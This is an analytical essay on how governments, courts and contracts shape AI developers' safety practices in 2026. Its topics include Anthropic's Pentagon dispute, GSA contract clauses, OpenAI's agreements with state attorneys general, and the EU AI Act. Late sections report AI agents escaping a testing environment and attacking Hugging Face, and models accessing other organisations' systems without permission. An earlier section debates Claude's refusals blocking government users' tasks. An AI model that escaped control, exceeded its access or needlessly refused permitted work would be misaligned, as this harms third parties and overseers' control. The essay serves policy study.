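Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and that Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Fable 5.1 also lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which seems to overlap with the behaviour that Anthropic had trained a classifier to block in June. The change breaks none of Anthropic's published promises, because the company had agreed to let officials test new safeguards, not to keep a particular one. But it shows how quickly a technical condition can go out of date. If the government had written the June classifier into a permanent rule, Anthropic might have had to keep blocking useful security work after judging it safe to allow.

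According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 went only to certain American organisations at first, while Anthropic coordinated with the government on admitting others. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access through its verification programmes, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

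The government was satisfied by September. "They've done what we asked," Lutnick told Axios on the day Anthropic released the 5.1 models. His remark is some evidence that Anthropic kept its promises, because officials know whether they received early access, staff and compute. But he didn't say which promises he meant, he had negotiated the settlement himself, and he spoke two months before the 5.2 release. His remark also doesn't show how long government testers had with either set of models, or whether Anthropic acted on anything they found.

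The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before June. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had done so with a new model. This did not breach Anthropic's June promises, because it had made them to the US government.

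## AI purchasing by the US government

A government can use its contracts to make AI developers adopt safety practices, but also to remove limits that developers have set. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon barred it from defence work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, drafted a similar demand for AI suppliers in general.

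### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy that applied to the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

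Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the military obeyed the limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Here a company set limits for the government, but the compliance condition C ≤ pL still applies. Because p was close to zero, the limits depended mostly on the Pentagon's willingness to honour its contracts.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If Anthropic was right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law would not have been enough to prevent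 it.

The Pentagon replied that military decisions belonged to the president and his commanders, not to a supplier. Under Secretary Emil Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. This objection has some merit, because no commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits.

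On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use. The two threats were inconsistent, because the military would be unlikely to force a company to supply software that it considered a danger to its own systems.

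Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

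Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that it too had ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. To enforce these limits, it relied on existing law and Pentagon policy, which its contract cited, and on technical safeguards that it would run itself. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He was not neutral, having just lost the business to OpenAI, but the two companies did ask for different things. Anthropic wanted to ban two uses even where the law allowed them, whereas OpenAI's limits seem mostly to have restated what law and policy already required.

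### Why Anthropic could afford to refuse

The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement could bring in less than 1% of that. Under the acceptance condition, C ≤ q(V − O), a company should pay at most $100 million a year to keep this contract, and that much only if it would otherwise be certain to lose the contract and all the revenue from it were profit.

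Losing contractors' defence work would have cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract itself. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by between 50% and 100%, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly maximum under the contract. Anthropic made the estimate for its own lawsuit, so it had a reason to overestimate, but the government offered no evidence against it. More than 100 business customers also told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

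The contract's size therefore explains why Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's money, but not why it held out once Hegseth had threatened the rest of its defence-related business. Anthropic may have doubted the threat, because Hegseth was claiming a power to forbid private companies from dealing with each other, and a court might well stop him. Agreeing would also have harmed Anthropic in ways that a contract's price doesn't reflect. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Its reputation for safety probably also helps it recruit staff and win customers.

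The refusal then cost Anthropic less than it had feared. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of two designations. Government lawyers later pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin answered that this growth came after she had stopped the measures. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

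The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos model. The June export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers and secured an agreement within 18 days, although Anthropic largely supported the duties it was asked to accept.

### Two designations, two rulings

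Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence purchasing law that grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
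| Other measures before the court | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Evidence of a security risk | Too little to justify the measures | "Ample support" |
| Chance to respond | None beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld by two votes to one |

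In San Francisco, the government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim, since Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

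The remaining reason was a loss of trust, which the memo attributed largely to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" statements in the press. Lin held that punishing the company for those statements violated the First Amendment. She also held that the government should have heard Anthropic's side first, and that the law covers sabotage by an adversary, not a dispute over contract terms. In her view, Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

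An email from Michael is particularly damaging to the government's case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. It seems unlikely that he would have been ready to sign a contract with a company he expected to sabotage military systems. Lin still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, provided it did so lawfully.

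The D.C. Circuit majority saw the case as an ordinary dispute between a buyer and a seller. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports two further reasons: restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation overseas. The majority also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

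Lin had examined what appear to be some of the same incidents and found little in them. The refusals she considered came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The argument over the military operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use there.

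Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). The courts may have split partly because the 2010 law covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person".

The majority was right that a buyer may insist on the terms it needs. But besides ending a purchase, the designation stops contractors from using Claude in Pentagon systems for jobs such as writing software, where neither of Anthropic's limits would normally matter. The reasoning could also apply to other developers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried at the hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black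 box". Both descriptions fit every large language model, so the Pentagon could use them against any developer it had stopped trusting.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and warns that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

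The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other federal work and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

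### The General Services Administration's clause

In March 2026 GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause for its AI contracts. The clause would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting policy of the developer, even when the developer was not a party to the contract. An agency that bought Claude through a reseller would therefore have had these rights too.

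The draft also said that a system must not refuse a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", but that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. A developer can limit a model by training it to refuse, adding a separate filter, or banning a use in the contract. The draft would have removed the contractual ban and probably the filter, but it might have left refusals learned in training.

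Other parts of the same draft would have made AI systems easier to supervise.

| Term in the March draft | Likely effect on safety | Could the government check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any lawful purpose | Removes the developer's limits on use | Yes, by using the system |
| No refusals based on the supplier's policies | Removes some safeguards | Yes, by sending requests |
| Notice within seven days of finding that a change has weakened safeguards | Warns agencies of new risks | Partly, by testing the system before and after |
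| Summaries of the steps an AI system took | Helps staff to spot errors | Partly, since a summary may leave things out |
| Government tests at any time, including for safety | Can reveal dangerous behaviour | Yes, because the government runs the tests |

The last term would have given officials much of what an outside assessor needs. They could have tested the system agencies were using, with questions the supplier had not seen, and suspended it until the supplier fixed any problems they found. That would have raised p considerably for anything a test can reveal. But GSA attached its clearest financial penalty to the "unbiased AI principles", which require truthful answers and political neutrality. If an agency ended a contract because the AI broke these principles, the supplier would have had to pay the cost of removing its system. The draft set no similar charge for failing a safety test.

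The draft also let an agency and a supplier agree on different licence terms for a particular order. A developer whose model an agency badly needed might therefore have negotiated to restore its own limits, but a supplier with many close competitors would have had little chance of doing so.

After industry objected, GSA delayed the clause and issued a revised draft in June. Comments were due by 3 August, according to Edwards (2026), in *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*. The new draft focused on large language models and the government data they handle, and it defined separate roles for the companies that develop, supply, integrate and operate them. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported that contractors thought it an improvement but still wanted changes. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies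 that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the principles on bias, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA has issued a final version of the clause as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before completing a formal rulemaking, which is still to come. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final text includes changes based on some of the public comments. The clause took effect on 19 October, as *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) had reported it would.

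*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the main changes from the March draft. The draft covered AI of every kind, but the final clause applies only where a language model is a material part of the product and handles government data. It doesn't apply to a model that a contractor uses only in its own internal systems. The draft made the main contractor responsible for the developer's compliance, while the final clause calls for best efforts in choosing and overseeing subcontractors, backed by the subcontractors' own attestations. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours.

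These attestations resemble the self-assessments the Pentagon has used for cybersecurity, and they share that weakness unless someone tests the model. GSA also kept the rule that its clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. How far this loosens safety limits depends on what each contract allows the government to do with the model. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

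### Denying contracts to developers that fail a safety review

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that the government deny federal contracts to AI developers that fail a safety review.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, such a threat might persuade a developer with a contract worth $100 million a year to pay for a review that costs $10 million in staff time and computing power, but it would not persuade the developer to accept a long delay. Suppose a company earns $14 billion a year and loses 10% of its revenue for as long as a release is delayed. A one-month delay would cost it about $117 million, more than the contract would bring in over a year. The government would have much more leverage if a failed review also kept the developer's models out of contractors' federal work, since Anthropic put the value of its defence-related business in the billions.

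But a wider exclusion is harder to carry out. The Pentagon gave itself months to stop using Claude, and other agencies started using Mythos while the government was defending its ban in court. If the best model for a task failed its review, officials would be under pressure to grant an exception, just as they were with SpaceX and Boeing. A developer that expected an exception would have less reason to fix the problem. The threat would be more believable if agencies could switch to another model quickly, and if a developer that failed a review lost new orders before systems already in use were affected.

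A safety review would probably be easier to defend in court than the measures against Anthropic. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both accepted that the government can choose its suppliers, and testing a product before buying it is an ordinary part of that choice. Under the Supreme Court's *AOSI* decision, the government may also decide what its own money pays for. The review would be harder to defend if it also covered models the government did not intend to buy, or if officials used a failing grade to punish a company for its opinions. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions.

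The government would also have to decide which version of a model to review. Anthropic supplies the military with a version of Claude that has fewer safeguards than the public one. If reviewers tested only the public version, a developer could pass and then remove the safeguards to meet a government demand that the model be available for all lawful uses. If they tested the government's version, it might fail because of the government's own contract terms.

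## OpenAI's restructuring and the White House accord

In October 2025 OpenAI made safety promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have tried to block its restructuring. Eleven months later it joined five other companies in a White House accord on AI safety. President Trump publicly offered the companies nothing in return.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. In 2024 it planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

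State attorneys general supervise charities because the people a charity is meant to help are usually too scattered to go to court. In Delaware the attorney general represents those people, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that hold assets or do business in California. OpenAI didn't need a licence from either attorney general, but either could have sued to block the conversion.

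A lawsuit would have been expensive even if OpenAI had won it. SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The risk of losing that funding made the cost of delay, D, very large, though losing funding is not the same as losing profit. OpenAI also wanted a structure that would let it sell shares to the public. Fortune (2025) reports that, in a related deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

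Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, the company announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control. Jennings hired an investment bank to examine the finances and announced on 28 October that she would not object to the restructuring. Bonta's office had signed its own agreement with OpenAI the day before. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth about $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025).

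### What OpenAI promised

The main terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings obtained very similar ones. In this table, "the company" is the new public benefit corporation.

| Promise | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Both attorneys general, in court |
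| The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop a release | The committee, under a contract between the nonprofit and the company; both attorneys general if OpenAI ignores or weakens it |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The nonprofit, by removing directors; both attorneys general, in court |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers | Both attorneys general, in court |
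| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of the state | California, which can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and then go to court |
| The company's senior staff are available to meet California's officials every quarter | California, in court |

The committee can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. xAI avoided its limit on lying by reading it narrowly, but a narrow reading would not prevent OpenAI's committee from acting.

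The directors' duty is stricter than usual for a public benefit corporation, because they are barred from considering shareholders' returns on questions of safety. But it would be hard to enforce, because a director could argue that a profitable launch serves the mission by paying for research, and an attorney general would have to show that this was not the real reason. The Justice Department had the same difficulty proving why Live Nation had sent a venue fewer concerts.

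Most of the safety terms required little change from OpenAI because they preserved arrangements it already had. The nonprofit's board had given the committee its authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the committee's power of approval as "consistent with current practice". OpenAI's larger concession was to abandon its plan to free the business from the nonprofit. The attorneys general stopped OpenAI from removing that safeguard but added few new ones.

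California also obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state. This resembles the job and investment promises that Ginsburg and Wright criticise in merger settlements, but it also keeps OpenAI within easy reach of California's courts.

The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only California and OpenAI are parties, so the memorandum gives OpenAI's employees and users no right to sue. It provides for no independent monitor and sets no penalty. If OpenAI broke a promise and lost in court, a judge might only order it to keep the promise. Bonta kept all his other powers over charities, which are a more serious threat, but a court would be reluctant to unwind a restructuring that investors had relied on. Delaware's announcement names no court or penalty, so Jennings would presumably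 rely on her general powers.

California's right to notice is also weaker than a right to refuse. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. Bonta would have three weeks to study such a decision, and would then have to persuade a judge to stop it.

### The first year under the agreements

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would be independent of the company. KPBS reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would protect that independence. Months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had answered a petition against the conversion in a letter to Bonta, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

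*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that within a year at least one director besides the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would serve only the nonprofit. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. California's terms called for a "current" director, while Delaware's allowed a new one. The practical result is similar, and the review accepts that OpenAI met the minimum, but the nine directors on both boards can still outvote the two who serve only the nonprofit.

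The review also describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and another director held personal stakes. OpenAI had promised "robust" policies on conflicts of interest, but the memorandum doesn't define "robust". It also lets the company's board decide which of its members count as independent.

In one complaint, the review faults OpenAI over a duty to give the safety committee enough staff and money, but the memorandum contains no such duty. That omission is itself a problem, because part-time directors without their own staff depend on the company to tell them what is going wrong.

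In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

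The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, which didn't help here because OpenAI had not released these models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it could act on the earlier escapes only if someone noticed and reported them. The memorandum doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has ever stopped a release.

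Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Jennings also served a subpoena, as *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November. Two weeks later California sued OpenAI (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In a September 2025 letter quoted by Whitford, the two attorneys general had warned OpenAI's board that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment. Bonta has now acted on that warning, which should make future threats from his office more credible.

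His lawsuit, however, relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which would apply even if OpenAI had never signed the memorandum. Those laws allow civil penalties, which the memorandum does not. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California "timely information" about its operations before their quarterly meetings, but it doesn't specifically require the company to report safety incidents or open its records. Such a requirement would have raised p, the chance of catching a violation, much more than the right to meet each quarter.

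No court has ruled on California's allegations. OpenAI has since disclosed other incidents and asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with independent audits and shutdown controls. Altman said the company would also delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Four commitments at the White House

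Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

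1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
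4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These commitments respond to real failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during testing. Unlike the states' agreements with OpenAI, the accord calls for someone outside the company to examine its safety controls.

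The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty, though it mentions that the government might one day turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

The accord states no reward for signing, so V − O is formally zero, but the companies had other reasons to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic already supported outside assessment, so they gave up little. All six accepted the same commitments, so none took on a burden that the other signers had avoided. They may also have hoped to prevent stricter rules, or to stay on good terms with an administration that had shut down Anthropic's models in June. Nobody can say how much each reason mattered, but if the last one did, the companies believed the government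 had leverage over them that isn't mentioned in the accord.

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an alternative, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He used a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the result doesn't show how many senators would have supported the bill in an ordinary vote.

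Trump had likewise cut the voluntary review period in his June executive order from 90 days to 30 before signing it (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had proposed three stronger bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, making access to the whole American market conditional on safety.

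### What the December deadlines leave open

The accord had no dates at first. In October the task force responsible for it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on a schedule, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out.

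| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

An outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. It is much harder to know what the hiring will achieve, because the auditor has no deadline and no item on the list requires a company to publish the findings. Each company will also hire its own auditor, as Facebook did with PwC, and could give it an equally narrow task. The companies have not yet set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor hired in December may have little to audit against until February.

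The new controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", but neither the companies nor the White House has defined these areas, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. There is also no deadline for fully implementing the controls. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient but may make it harder for officials to learn that one company is doing worse than the others.

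### What became of the 2023 commitments

The Biden White House had tried a similar approach in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments. Eight more, including Nvidia, followed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI had not made such commitments before.

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, using both outside experts and their own staff, and to protect model weights from theft. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September group, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best model the company had already produced. These commitments would therefore not cover a less powerful model with a dangerous new ability. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations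 covered much the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero. But the public had no other way to tell whether a company was keeping its commitments.

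More recent evidence also covers the companies' own safety policies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, reported that the largest developers had weakened important commitments as their models improved. It gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades depend on the institute's own view of good safety practice, but they fit the earlier finding that companies keep voluntary promises very unevenly.

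### Enforcement, detail and checking

| | OpenAI's agreements with the states | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The attorneys general can go to court, but there is no set penalty | None |
| Detail | Specific on who controls the company and who can stop a release; vague on safety practices | Four kinds of check, with the standards left to the companies |
| Checking | Notice, meetings and access to some documents | An outside auditor, chosen by each company |

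The state agreements are much easier to enforce than the accord, because Bonta can point to a named committee, a list of its powers and a court that OpenAI has agreed to obey. But nearly all their precise terms concern OpenAI's governance, and OpenAI could comply with them all while testing dangerous models carelessly. The accord deals with safety more directly and provides for a better check, but a company could ignore the auditor's report without breaking any law.

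The accord's promises may still gain some legal force once companies advertise them. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's public assurances that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring. A state could likewise sue a company for deception if the company falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls. The FTC could sue too, and in October it demanded documents about safety from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2012, however, it could not fine Facebook for a first offence of this kind. Such a case also needs a statement specific enough to be false, and it would be hard to prove that a company never had the "aim" of holding a board meeting by the end of January.

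## Entry to the European and Chinese markets

A developer can ignore the White House accord and still sell its models. It has less choice in the European Union and China, which both impose legal duties on companies that offer AI to the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for large-scale dangers and report to a regulator. China requires providers of chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register before they launch. The assessment mostly covers the content of a service's answers.

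### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act has basic rules for all general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about a month.

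Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss some of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The Commission says it is also reviewing the threshold.

Under the stricter duties in RGPD's *Article 55*, a developer must evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2027 to comply for models already on sale, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

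### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The table gives the main requirements of the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

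| Requirement | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Define measurable levels of risk for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the safeguards each level calls for | Two weeks before launch |
| Model report | Justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and supply test results with random samples of the model's output | By launch, then usually every six months for its most capable models |
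| Outside evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model or a search finds no suitable evaluator | Before launch, with access for other evaluators afterwards |
| Incident reports | Tell the EU's AI Office what happened, who suffered harm and how the company is responding | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

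A company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sets the risk levels itself, much as xAI set its own limit on lying. But the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, gets the company's framework without redactions and can ask for more samples from the tests, so the company can't quietly reinterpret its limits.

The rules on outside evaluators are stricter than the ones under which PwC assessed Facebook in 2017. An evaluator may not depend on the company financially. After launch, other evaluators normally get free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the company can usually delay publication of their findings by at most 30 working days. But the company still selects the evaluators, and it can skip the test before launch if it can't find an evaluator.

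The AI Office receives the model report when the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the company has acted in good faith and sent an interim version. A company can therefore start selling before any official has read the evidence. This problem is milder than the similar one with accelerated drug approval, because the AI developer must have finished its tests before the sale begins.

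### Who signed, and who refused

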